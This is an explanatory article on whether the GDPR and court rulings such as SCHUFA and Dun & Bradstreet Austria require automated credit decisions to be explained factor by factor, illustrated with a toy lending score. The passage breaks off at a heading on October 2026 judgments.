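# Must an automated decision be explained in full? Legal duties to state every influencing factor, and the human preference for short explanations

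## What would it mean to state every factor behind a decision?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes without meaningful human involvement. A bank may refuse a loan this way, an employer may reject a job application, or a phone company may decline to offer a contract. The people affected often want to know why, and the law sometimes requires the company or authority to tell them. For instance, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". How much such a duty demands depends on what counts as an explanation, which could be a list of every factor that influenced the result or a sentence or two giving the reasons that matter to the person who asked.

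Most of these systems rely on a model, a procedure that takes in information about a person and returns a prediction, often as a number. Developers usually build a model by training it, which means running a learning algorithm on records of past cases, such as earlier borrowers and whether they repaid, until it arrives at a rule that fits those records well. Each piece of information the model takes as input is a factor, called a feature in machine learning. A recorded payment default (a debt the person failed to pay when due) is one factor, and the length of the person's credit history is another. In lending, the model's output is a number called a score, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below a cutoff.

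An explanation can describe how a model works in general or why it made one decision. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) calls these global and local explanations. "Every applicant with an income above €100,000 gets a loan" is global, and "you did not get the loan because your income is low" is local. A refused applicant will normally want a local explanation, and the disagreement over full and short explanations is mostly about local ones.

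### Full accounts and short ones

A complete attribution lists every factor that influenced a result and how much each contributed. A selective explanation gives only the few causes that matter to the listener. Suppose a doctor asks why a drug did not work for a patient. A full answer might mention, among other factors, that the patient has had the disease for ten years, has eleven over-expressed genes and breaks the drug down unusually fast. A short answer might be that this patient, unlike another who recovered, has a combination of genes that weakens the drug.

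The medical example comes from the statistician Christoph Molnar, whose textbook also advises people who build models on which kind of explanation to give. In the chapter *Human-friendly Explanations*, Molnar recommends giving one to three reasons, "even if the world is more complex", because people do not expect a full list of causes and are used to picking out one or two. For those who need all the factors behind a particular prediction, Molnar recommends a "complete causal attribution" instead. They probably need one when the law requires them to specify all influencing features or when they are debugging a model.

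That wording comes from an early edition of Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning*. The third and current edition (2025) has a shorter, reorganised introductory part and a new chapter, *Goals of Interpretability*, which treats debugging and justifying a decision as separate goals. Molnar writes in that chapter that a person who wants to contest a refused loan needs some justification for the model's prediction.

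Debugging calls for the full list of factors because someone looking for an error does not know in advance which factor will matter. Molnar describes a model for hospital patients with pneumonia that had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often, but only because doctors gave them antibiotics earlier and more aggressively, and the model had no data on treatment. An explanation that gave two or three plausible reasons could easily have left out asthma. A refused applicant who suspects a mistake, or suspects that the lender used something it should not have, is in much the same position as the person debugging. This seems the best argument for a legal duty to state every factor. Molnar makes a more modest point about the case where a law requires all influencing features, and does not identify any such law.

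A full attribution may still be inaccurate. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, another chapter new to the third edition, describes attribution methods as presenting a prediction as the sum of its features' effects. The two best known are LIME and SHAP, the latter of which computes Shapley values, a way of dividing a result among its factors. Both produce estimates that act as a second model on top of the original, so Molnar warns that they may be less suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions than methods that only report what the model returns when an input changes. A company that followed the early edition and answered a demand for all factors with an attribution would be using the kind of method Molnar warns about in the later one. Fresz and colleagues also point out that most explanation methods are not causal, so the word "causal" needs some care.

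Fresz and colleagues treat completeness as a matter of degree. At one extreme, an explanation highlights a single input as the main cause, and at the other, it consists of the entire model with all its mathematical operations. Completeness has to be balanced against compactness, the size of the explanation, because a very long explanation tends to overwhelm people and a very short one tells them less. De Streel and Frenay (2020) distinguished four levels of explanation that the law might require: the main features, all features, the combination of features, and the whole model. They thought that developers could list all features for any machine learning model, but that explaining the combination requires either a transparent model, such as a decision tree, or new methods that explain an opaque model case by case. Giving the whole model as an explanation is an option only for some types of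 model. In a neural network, a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, which no human can follow from input to output.

Some philosophers do not see the shortfall as a defect. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that research on explaining such networks has been broadly right to put interpretability ahead of completeness and even realism.

### One refused applicant

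Suppose a lender uses a very simple model. Every applicant starts with 600 points. The model subtracts 100 points if the applicant has any payment defaults on file, no matter how many, and 20 points if the credit history is short. The lender refuses anyone with a score below 550.

One applicant has two defaults and a short history. Her score is 600 − 100 − 20 = 480, so the lender refuses her. The lender also has her address on file, but the model does not use it.

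With a model this small, anyone can work out how she would have fared with different data.

| Change to her file | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | Refusal |
| Either default removed | 480 | Refusal |
| Long credit history instead of short | 500 | Refusal |
| Either default removed, and long history | 500 | Refusal |
| Both defaults removed | 580 | Approval |
| Both defaults removed, and long history | 600 | Approval |

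The lender could tell her, "If you'd had no payment defaults on file, you would have got the loan." This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the result to change. Fresz and colleagues write that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell devised the method in 2018 to give people advice they can act on without revealing exactly how the model works.

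A counterfactual explanation is selective. Hers is true even though it leaves out the short history, the 600 starting points and the size of each deduction. But the lender has to word it carefully, because "if you had had one default fewer" would be false.

### Five meanings of "influencing factor"

If the applicant asks for every factor that influenced the decision, she could mean at least five different things, and each has a different right answer.

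She might mean all the data the lender holds about her. That list would include her address, the two defaults and the length of her credit history. It would help her check the file for mistakes, but it would be a poor explanation because her address made no difference to the decision.

If she means the data that the lender fed to the model, the list leaves out her address and contains three items. The lender can draw it up without any analysis, because its developers know what the inputs are. But some inputs may not have affected the decision. The second default, for example, went into the model but did not lower her score any further than the first already had. The absence of her address may also matter more to her than anything on the list. An applicant who suspects that a lender turned her down because of her neighbourhood wants to hear that her address played no part, and a list of inputs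 can reassure her only if she has reason to believe it is complete.

A stricter reading of "influence" counts an item of data only if changing it, while leaving the others as they are, would change the outcome. No item in the refusal passes this test. Removing one default does not help her because the other is still there, and a longer history brings her only to 500. A lender that applied the test literally would have to tell her that nothing influenced its decision, which is absurd. The test fails here because of overdetermination, where two factors would each have been enough for the result, so removing either one alone changes nothing.

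The answer also depends on whether "the result" means the score or the refusal. If it means the score, the same test produces a list with one entry, the short credit history, which is worth 20 points. But the short history has no bearing on her refusal, or on anyone else's under this lender's rules, because every applicant with a default scores 500 or lower and every applicant without one scores 580 or higher. A letter that reported every contribution to her score would therefore include an item that could not have changed the decision, and she might well spend the next few years building a longer history to no effect.

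The answer also depends on how finely the lender divides the data. Here each default is a separate factor. If the lender had first combined the two records into a single yes-or-no entry, "at least one default on file", the applicant, the points and the outcome would all be the same. But changing that entry alone would reverse the refusal, so the list would no longer be empty.

She could instead count data that change the result only in combination with other data. Both defaults then appear on the list as a pair, because removing them together raises her score to 580. The short history is still not on the list for the refusal, because it doesn't change that result in any combination, though all three items belong on the list for the score. This reading comes closest to what most people would call the reason for her refusal. It also takes the lender more work, because it has to test groups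 of factors as well as single ones.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2024) offer a way to distinguish these cases. They regard necessity and sufficiency as the building blocks of every successful explanation. A factor is necessary if the result would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it is enough to produce the result. Each of the applicant's two defaults is sufficient for the refusal, because one default keeps the score at 500 or below whatever the credit history, so neither default is necessary. The short history is neither necessary nor sufficient. A lender that looks only for necessary factors therefore finds none, while one that looks for sufficient factors finds two. A law that requires "every influencing factor" without specifying which kind leaves the lender to decide which list to send.

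Finally, she may have in mind causes that lie outside the input, the clearest of which is the cutoff. Her 480 points would have got her the loan if the cutoff had been 450. With a cutoff of 590, a short history would have been enough for a refusal even without a default, so the short history, irrelevant under the actual cutoff, would belong on the list. No attribution over the model's inputs will show this, because the cutoff is the lender's choice and not a fact about the applicant. A cutoff looks more like a ground than a factor, so the wording of some legal duties may fit it better. Bibal (2020) explains that public authorities should provide all the factual and legal grounds on which an administrative decision rests.

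The training data are another outside cause. If the lender derived its deductions from past borrowers' records, a different set of borrowers might have led it to deduct 40 points for a default. Her score would then have been 540, which is still narrowly a refusal. Some explanations do refer to the training data. Fresz and colleagues give the example of telling an applicant that similar people in the data had defaulted on a loan, possibly with some of those cases attached.

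The factors also include the events behind the data. She may have missed the payments because she was ill, or a clerk may have recorded a payment as missed when it had arrived on time. That error might be the most useful thing for her to find out, but nothing in the model would show it, and the lender may not know about it.

Once causes of this sort count, the list has no natural end. The illness had causes, and so did the lender's appetite for risk when it set the cutoff. In *Human-friendly Explanations*, Molnar gives the similar example of a stock market crash, in which millions of causes influenced millions of people. No letter to a refused applicant could list every such cause. Because the words "every factor" do not fix a stopping point, a legislator who wants lenders to disclose more than the input data will have to name each outside cause, probably starting with the cutoff.

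## Does the GDPR require every factor to be stated?

The GDPR's provisions on explaining automated decisions do not use the word "factor". They entitle a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase lawyers have argued about since the EU adopted the regulation in 2016. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered whether the phrase gives people a right to an exhaustive explanation. It ruled that companies must give a genuine, concise explanation of the individual decision. How much a company may leave out for brevity is still open to argument.

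### What the regulation provides

Three articles of the GDPR require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Article 13(2)(f) applies when an organisation collects data from the person directly, and Article 14(2)(g) applies when it obtains the data elsewhere, for example from a credit agency. Under both, the controller (the body that decides how to use personal data) must tell the data subject (the person the data are about) that it makes automated decisions. It must also give meaningful information about the logic and about what the processing is likely to mean for that person. Article 15(1)(h) lets people request the same information later. An applicant whom a lender has turned down would rely on Article 15, because notices under the other two articles normally go out before any decision is made.

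All three provisions refer to Article 22, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A controller may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

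Those safeguards do not include a right to an explanation. Only recital 71 mentions one, repeating the safeguards and adding a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles, in which the legislators explain their reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital does not create a binding duty on its own.

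Article 12 requires whatever a controller tells people under these provisions to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language. A lender that sent every applicant a list of two hundred factors would struggle to meet the requirement to be concise.

### Is there a right to explanation at all?

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the academic dispute in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They predicted that the new regulation would in effect create such a right, and they thought an adequate explanation would at least have to show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. They wanted it to answer, among other questions, which features play the largest role, and a short list would be enough for that.

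In a 2017 paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR gives people only a right to be informed about how a system works in general. Nobody can explain a particular decision until it exists, and Articles 13 and 14 apply when the controller obtains the data, so those articles can only concern the system in general. Article 15 has the same wording, including a reference to "envisaged" consequences, and they concluded that it goes no further. They also relied on the drafting history. The European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text, but the legislators left it in the recital, apparently on purpose.

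Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, also from 2017. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the data subject, who probably has no technical training, and must at least enable that person to use the other rights in the regulation. They also doubted that one could separate explaining the system from explaining a particular decision, because if a model always gives the same output for the same input, anyone who fully understands the system and knows the inputs can work out the decision.

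The refused loan applicant from the earlier example can calculate her own score once she knows the lender's starting points and deductions. The same would be true in principle if the lender had used a neural network, but a general description that she could read would no longer tell her why she got her result.

The EU's data protection regulators, then called the Article 29 Working Party, published guidelines on automated decisions (WP251) in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. They advised controllers to find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria for a decision, with real, tangible examples, and did not ask them to disclose the full algorithm. For access requests under Article 15, they suggested that controllers provide the factors they take into account and their respective weight "on an aggregate level", meaning for applicants in general rather than for the person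 who asked. This was close to the view of Wachter and her co-authors. But the regulators also wanted the information to be comprehensive enough for people to understand the reasons for the decision, and aggregate weights are often not enough for that.

### When is a score a decision?

These duties only help if the organisation that owes the explanation knows the logic. In lending, often a credit agency calculates a score and a bank acts on it. The agency can then object that it made no decision, while the bank cannot explain a score it did not calculate.

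The Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with an insufficient score. If the Court had ruled differently, applicants would have had nobody to ask how their scores were calculated.

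The SCHUFA ruling also affects which factors belong in the explanation. For the applicant with 480 points, the short credit history lowered her score but did not affect the refusal. If an outside agency had calculated her score and the lender had followed it, the score itself would be the decision, and the agency would have to include the short history in its explanation. The agency would not have to explain the 550-point cutoff, which it does not set. The applicant would have to ask the lender about that, and Article 15(1)(h) would oblige the lender to answer only if its own refusal also met the conditions of Article 22.

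### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The case that tested the six words began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer whom the court papers call CK. The operator refused on the ground that she was not creditworthy enough, after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already told her. It had sent her little more than a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting" in the calculation. Surprisingly, the information she received showed that her credit standing was very good.

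In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had breached Article 15(1)(h), or had at least not justified its silence properly. That ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet gave CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough. CK then turned to the Administrative Court in Vienna. The judges there thought they had to enforce the ruling, so they appointed an expert to work out exactly what the company should hand over.

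The expert's list was long. The table sets each item beside its equivalent for the simple lender in the earlier example.

| What the expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide | The equivalent for the simple lender |
|---|---|
| The personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | Two defaults and the length of the credit history |
| The mathematical formula behind the score | 600 points minus the deductions |
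| The value that CK received for each factor | −100 and −20 |
| The exact intervals within which different data receive the same value | Any number of defaults from one upwards costs 100 points, and any history below a certain length costs 20 |
| A list of scores under the same rule, from six months before CK's score to six months after it | A year of other applicants' scores |

For a model that simply adds up points, the first four items would be more than a complete attribution, because they include the formula as well as the contributions. CK could have used them to recalculate her score. The year of scores was meant instead to let her check that the company had told her the truth. The Vienna court believed that nothing less would allow this check. It had reason to be suspicious, because Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK information that made her look like an excellent customer, while the profile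 that the phone operator relied on marked her as unable to afford €10 a month.

In February 2022, the Vienna court sent the Court of Justice a long list of questions, including whether a company must disclose the influence of each input variable on the rating, and whether information is meaningful only if it enables the person to challenge the decision in a "real, profound and promising way". The Court of Justice paused the case until the SCHUFA judgment, and the Vienna court then confirmed that the judgment had not resolved its questions.

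### The Court's answer

The Court of Justice of the EU restated the main questions as a single question of whether the data subject may demand "an exhaustive explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. As usual, it considered the provision's wording, context and purpose.

The Court compared translations of the provision. The word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese, "relevant" in Romanian and "significant" in Spanish and Polish, while the English and German words can refer to either how intelligible or how valuable the information is. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a controller cannot pick the least demanding one. It also read "logic" broadly, citing the Czech and Polish terms, which translate as "procedure" and "principles". It concluded that the provision covers all relevant information about the procedure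 and principles by which a controller uses personal data automatically to obtain a specific result.

The Court read Article 15(1)(h) in the context of Article 12, which requires the information to be concise and intelligible. It held that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. Drawing on recital 71, it found that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism worked and the result it produced.

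The Court's ruling settled the main point of the 2017 dispute against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. They were right that recital 71 is not binding, but the Court found the right to an explanation in Article 15, which is. The explanation must also describe the procedure the controller actually applied to the person's data, so a general account of how the system treats applicants is not enough.

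The Court also held that a controller does not satisfy Article 15(1)(h) by merely handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. Nor can a controller refuse to explain on the ground that its calculations are complicated. It must describe what it did so that the person can understand which of her personal data it used. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), has slightly fuller wording, under which people must also be able to understand how the controller used the data. The release is not binding, but it is hard to see how a person could understand the procedure from a bare list of data.

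For credit profiles, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This sounds like a counterfactual explanation, and companies will presumably want to treat it as one. But the Court left the assessment to the national judges and did not promise that a what-if statement would always be enough. Explaining "the extent to which a variation" changes the result could also take more than a single sentence.

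For the refused loan applicant, the lender's one-sentence statement about her defaults describes one variation. A fuller reading of the suggestion would cover the effect of changing each item and the relevant combinations, producing something like the six-row table of her possible scores and outcomes. A lender could also follow the suggestion badly by varying only one item at a time. Because either of her two defaults was enough for refusal, the lender could truthfully report that no single change would have helped her, which is unlikely to count as meaningful information.

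The Court was stricter about whether an explanation is accurate than about how long it is. If the profile that led to CK's refusal differed from the result Dun & Bradstreet had sent her, the company had to explain the difference, including how it arrived at the profile actually used. A clear, short and plausible explanation still breaches the GDPR if it describes a different calculation from the one used.

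### Did the Court reject completeness?

The judgment can be read as rejecting a right to a complete explanation after considering one. The question put to the Court used the word "exhaustive", but the answer uses "relevant" and "concise" instead. Conciseness is also a separate requirement from intelligibility, so a list of eighty factors in plain language might be intelligible but still too long. The Court would not have suggested a what-if statement if every factor had to appear, since such statements leave most factors out.

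It is also possible that the Court objected only to complete explanations that people cannot understand. It held that the provision covers *all* relevant information, and repeated the phrase when it considered the context. It found the *mere* communication of a complex formula insufficient, which leaves open whether a controller must supply a simpler formula, or figures together with an explanation. Nothing in the reasoning suggests that the Court would object to a full account that was short and clear.

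These two interpretations lead to the same result for a neural network with hundreds of inputs, because no complete explanation of it could be concise. They differ for the simple scoring models long common in lending, such as the one in the loan example, which fits into two sentences. If the Court rejected complete explanations as such, the lender may mention only the defaults. If it rejected only unintelligible ones, the lender has no good excuse for withholding the points, although it might still argue that some of them are irrelevant.

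The Court's reasoning seems to better fit the view that it rejected complete explanations only when they are unintelligible, since every reason it gave for excluding the formula and the step-by-step description concerned their form. But that view does not create a right to every factor, because the right covers only "relevant" information, and what is relevant depends on the right's purpose. If the decision is the lender's refusal, the lender can defend leaving out the short credit history, which could not have changed the outcome. The history becomes relevant if the decision is the score, as in SCHUFA.

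However, a factor that contributes little to a score can still be relevant. The right of access also exists so that people can check whether a controller processes their data lawfully. An applicant's sex or address might contribute only two points and still be the most relevant factor for someone who suspects discrimination. A company that always reports only the three largest contributions could therefore fail to meet the judgment's requirements.

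If "every factor" means all the personal data that the lender holds about the applicant, other parts of Article 15 do in principle require the full list. The opening words of Article 15(1) give people access to their personal data, and the Court pointed out that they can use this right to check whether the data are correct. Article 15(3) adds a right to a copy. The right of access also covers the credit profile that the company generated about her.

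The judgment also points towards a full list of the data that went into the model, at least the personal data, since the applicant must be able to understand which personal data the controller used. It does not clearly require a figure for how much each item contributed. The cutoff could count as part of the procedure "actually applied" if the refusal itself is the decision. The judgment does not address the records a developer used to train the model or the events behind the data.

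### Trade secrets and other people's data

Requiring only the relevant factors creates a practical problem, because the controller chooses them and the applicant cannot see what is missing. The company may also have its own reasons for being brief. Dun & Bradstreet's main argument throughout was that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law supported it. Section 4(6) of Austria's Data Protection Act generally gave people no right of access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret.

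The Court found such a rule incompatible with the GDPR. EU law requires competing interests to be balanced case by case, so a member state may not fix the outcome in advance. Trade secrets and the personal data of third parties deserve protection, and recital 63 expressly mentions trade secrets and the copyright in software. But protecting them cannot leave the person with no information at all.

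A company that considers some of the information protected must instead disclose it to the competent supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the data subject may see. The Vienna court had proposed a similar procedure, called a "black box", in which a judge examines the material but the applicant does not. The Court of Justice took the procedure from its own 2023 judgment on disclosing personal data in national court proceedings. Under that judgment, the judge may order full or partial disclosure, or none, depending on what the parties need for an effective remedy.

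The same route applies to the year of scores that the expert wanted. Those scores belong to other customers, who have their own data protection rights, so CK has no automatic claim to them. A judge could still examine them to see whether the company had applied one rule to everybody.

This lets a judge or an authority receive a much fuller account than the applicant does, but it only partly answers the Vienna court's worry about false explanations. That court had asked whether the person must receive enough information to check its accuracy. The Court of Justice replied that the explanation must describe what the company really did, and that people can check their own data, but it did not give CK the means to test the explanation herself, so she depends on an authority or a court to do it. The disclosure procedure starts only when a company claims that information is protected. If the company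 instead sends a short and misleading letter, CK has to persuade the authority to use its general power under Article 58 to demand the information it needs for its work. Cases in Germany, Austria and the Netherlands show more clearly what companies have had to hand over in practice.

### The proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 on 19 November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The article begins with a person's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision and then lists three exceptions. The Commission's version would begin by saying that a controller may take such decisions if one of the same three conditions applies. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. In a case like CK's, the fact that a clerk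 could have looked at the application would then no longer count against the phone operator.

European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026), a network of civil liberties groups, objected to the new structure, describing it as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data protection regulators were milder. In their joint opinion of February 2026, they asked for clarification so that the changes would be meaningful and legally sound, as reported in SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

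The member states then moved back towards the existing text. By March, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22's structure. A later compromise text of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again opens the article with the person's right. Its recitals still keep the Commission's point that, for contracts, a controller is not prevented from automating a decision just because a human could take it.

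The May draft does not amend Article 15(1)(h), so the Court's interpretation would survive. A new exemption from the information duties in Article 13, meant for cases such as a craftsman's dealings with clients, would not apply to controllers that make automated decisions. A recital in the draft would allow controllers to layer their Article 13 notices, with a simple text first and further information behind it, to balance "the need for completeness and easy understanding". The recital is only a draft and does not concern access requests, but it suggests that a duty to be intelligible does not remove the need for completeness.

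A different amendment could matter more to refused applicants. The Commission wanted to let controllers charge for an access request, or reject it, if the person abuses the right of access for purposes other than data protection. A company might invoke that rule against someone who asks for an explanation to prepare a discrimination claim. SCL reports that the regulators warned that using access rights for a wider purpose should not automatically count as abuse. Under the Council's May text, the controller must demonstrate an abusive intention, for example where someone offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit.

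Member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament does not have a position yet, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February, and the two sides can start negotiating a final text only then. Until they finish, the 2016 text of Article 22 applies.

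## What have courts and regulators ordered companies to disclose?

The phrase "meaningful information" does not specify what a company must tell a refused applicant, so courts and regulators have decided this case by case. Several of the clearest answers come from cases against SCHUFA. In 2014 Germany's highest civil court allowed SCHUFA to keep the weights of its factors secret. A regional court in Bavaria later ordered it to put a figure on every item of data. In 2026 the highest civil court expected SCHUFA to explain the weights, but only for scores that had decided whether somebody got a contract.

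### When the weights were a trade secret

On 28 January 2014, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled on a claim by a woman whose car loan had at first fallen through because SCHUFA had given out wrong information about her. SCHUFA sent her its data on her and her scores, but she also wanted to know how it had calculated the scores. The BGH held that she was entitled to know which data had gone into the calculation, but not how SCHUFA had used them. *Umbruch in der Score-Welt* (Blasek, 2025) lists the trade secrets the court protected: the score formula, the general quantities used in the calculation, the weight of each element, and the way SCHUFA forms its comparison groups, which are groups of people with similar data whose past behaviour SCHUFA uses to predict whether someone will pay.

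The BGH applied the German data protection act of the time, since the GDPR did not yet exist. It reasoned that the right of access should let people see the facts behind their score and react to them, which they could do without knowing the weights. The applicant with 480 points would probably disagree. If she knew only that the lender had used two defaults and a short credit history, she could correct a mistake in any of them, but she would not know which correction was worth the effort.

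In an interview from the day after the ruling, the University of Oldenburg's *Kenne kein anderes Land mit so strengem Datenschutz*, the legal scholar Jürgen Taeger said that the BGH had only confirmed what other courts had already decided for convincing reasons.

SCHUFA continued to rely on the ruling after the GDPR took effect in 2018. According to Blasek, people who asked for their data received a good deal of general information, including the name of the statistical method (logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome), but not which items affected their own scores or by how much. SCHUFA calculated its six scores for different industries from more than 250 criteria, so a person had little chance of guessing which ones mattered.

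In June 2020 the data protection commissioner of Hesse found that SCHUFA's standard disclosures were enough, and accepted that revealing specific weights would harm the company's competitive position. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that a court later sided with the applicant.

### The Bayreuth order

The Bayreuth Regional Court (Landgericht, or LG) gave its judgment on 29 April 2025, two months after the Court of Justice had ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) concerns a woman who had applied to one bank after another for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000. They all refused, mostly without giving reasons, although some mentioned her poor SCHUFA score. She told the court that she felt like an outcast.

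The claimant asked the court to declare SCHUFA's automated scoring of her unlawful, to order SCHUFA to involve a human in future, and to forbid it from using data including her age, sex and address. She also sought at least €5,000 in damages and a full account of how SCHUFA had calculated her scores, including the method, parameters, risk classes and weights.

Most of her claims failed, and she had to bear three quarters of the costs. The court would not rule on scoring in general, because whether scoring is lawful depends on the individual case. It remarked that SCHUFA can calculate scores however it likes, as long as it does not send a particular score to a particular customer who relies on it. The claim about age and sex failed because SCHUFA said it used them only for identification, and nothing in the file contradicted this.

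But the court did order an explanation. It covers 19 enquiries by banks and other companies between December 2022 and October 2023, which produced 34 scores, since SCHUFA sometimes sent the same company as many as four. For each score, SCHUFA must state:

- the result and the probability of payment it reported to the company
- which of the woman's stored data it used
- what the score would have been without each of those items

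The court also required SCHUFA to group similar items that make no difference to the score individually, and to state what the score would be without the whole group.

A letter following the Bayreuth pattern would show the applicant in the earlier example that her score is 480, and that it would be 580 without her two payment defaults or 500 without her short credit history. Without the grouping rule, the lender could list the defaults separately and report that removing either one alone would leave her score at 480. She might then conclude that the defaults were harmless.

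The rule works only if the items are similar. Suppose the lender took off the same 100 points for a payment default, an entry in the public register of debtors, or both, and she had both. Removing only one would leave her score at 480. A default and a register entry are arguably different kinds of data, so a lender that followed the order exactly could report that neither had any effect. The order also doesn't specify what SCHUFA should assume about an item it omits. A score "without" the credit history could be the score of someone with a long history, an average one or none.

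The Bayreuth order comes closer to requiring a complete attribution than anything the Court of Justice had asked for. SCHUFA must list every item that went into the score, including those that had no effect, and give a number for each. This would also help someone who suspects that a forbidden factor played a part, because a court can later hold SCHUFA to its list. The order does not cover the cutoffs that the banks applied or the records from which SCHUFA derived its weights.

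### Why the court chose what-if figures

LG Bayreuth took the idea of what-if figures from the Court of Justice's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It considered them transparent enough mainly because people can use them. Someone who knows what lowered her score can try to avoid doing it again. The BGH had named a similar purpose in 2014 but concluded that people did not need the weights.

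The court said that a formula, by contrast, would be no use to the woman, while third parties interested in SCHUFA's trade secrets could do a lot with it. The court saw no sign that anybody could rebuild SCHUFA's system from the what-if figures. It also doubted that the program was SCHUFA's main asset, since SCHUFA's market position probably depends more on the many companies that regularly report data to it. SCHUFA had also announced that it meant to give similar information in future, which made it hard to argue that doing so would ruin the business.

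That reasoning fits a system with hundreds of criteria better than a simple one. In the example with three items of data, the applicant can work out both deductions and the 600 starting points from the figures 580 and 500. The trade secret would remain protected only because she would not know the rules for data she does not have.

The court awarded the woman €3,000 in damages for her sense of powerlessness. She could not be sure which data counted for or against her or how she should behave, and the court regarded this as more than a bad mood. It kept the sum down partly because the banks would quite possibly have refused her a loan even if she had received a proper explanation.

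The damages were for SCHUFA's breach of Article 22 as well as the missing explanation. The court found that no legal exception allowed the automated decisions and that SCHUFA had no procedure for the safeguards the article requires. The claimant could dispute individual entries in her file, but that is different from those safeguards. The judgment was provisionally enforceable, so she could demand the explanation before the judgment became final if she put up security.

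### Who has to prove that the score mattered?

Under the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment, producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on the score. A refused applicant does not normally know whether the bank did so, because the bank keeps its procedures to itself and SCHUFA can truthfully say that it does not see them either.

LG Bayreuth presumed that banks rely on SCHUFA's scores, because they pay for them, unless SCHUFA proved otherwise. The court thought it would be very unusual for a clerk in high-volume consumer business to look again at an application after a bad score. The woman still had to show that each company had refused her a specific contract. When the court went through the list of enquiries with her, she ruled out some herself, including one for a newspaper subscription that was still running.

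Other courts required more proof from the person scored. In June 2025 the Higher Regional Court (Oberlandesgericht, or OLG) in Nuremberg considered the appeal of a man whose base score was 9.91 per cent. In OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the judges gave notice that they unanimously intended to reject the appeal. They held that he had to prove the score was decisive, and that the credit agency did not have to help him by describing what its customers did, because it knew no more about that than he did.

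The Nuremberg judges reasonably pointed out that the man's score, even if bad, may not have been why one bank refused him an overdraft. Besides any score, the agency had told the bank about two payment defaults and an entry in the register of debtors, and a bank would usually refuse credit on those facts alone. Lenders also look at income and assets, which the agency had no information about.

Overdetermination is a problem here too. If the raw data alone would have led to a refusal, a court may find that the score was not decisive. The man would then have no claim to an explanation from the agency, however misleading the score was. He could seek one from the bank, but only if the bank had automated the refusal itself.

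The Nuremberg Higher Regional Court also took the view that a refusal has a serious effect only if it concerns something important to the way a person lives, which the person cannot get elsewhere even on clearly worse terms. A shop's insistence on a particular payment method would not qualify. By contrast, the Leipzig Regional Court had held in May 2024 that the abstract danger of a company relying on the score was enough. The Nuremberg court rejected this because an agency can never rule out that some customer follows its scores blindly, so the Court of Justice's condition would have no effect.

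### Four judgments in October 2026

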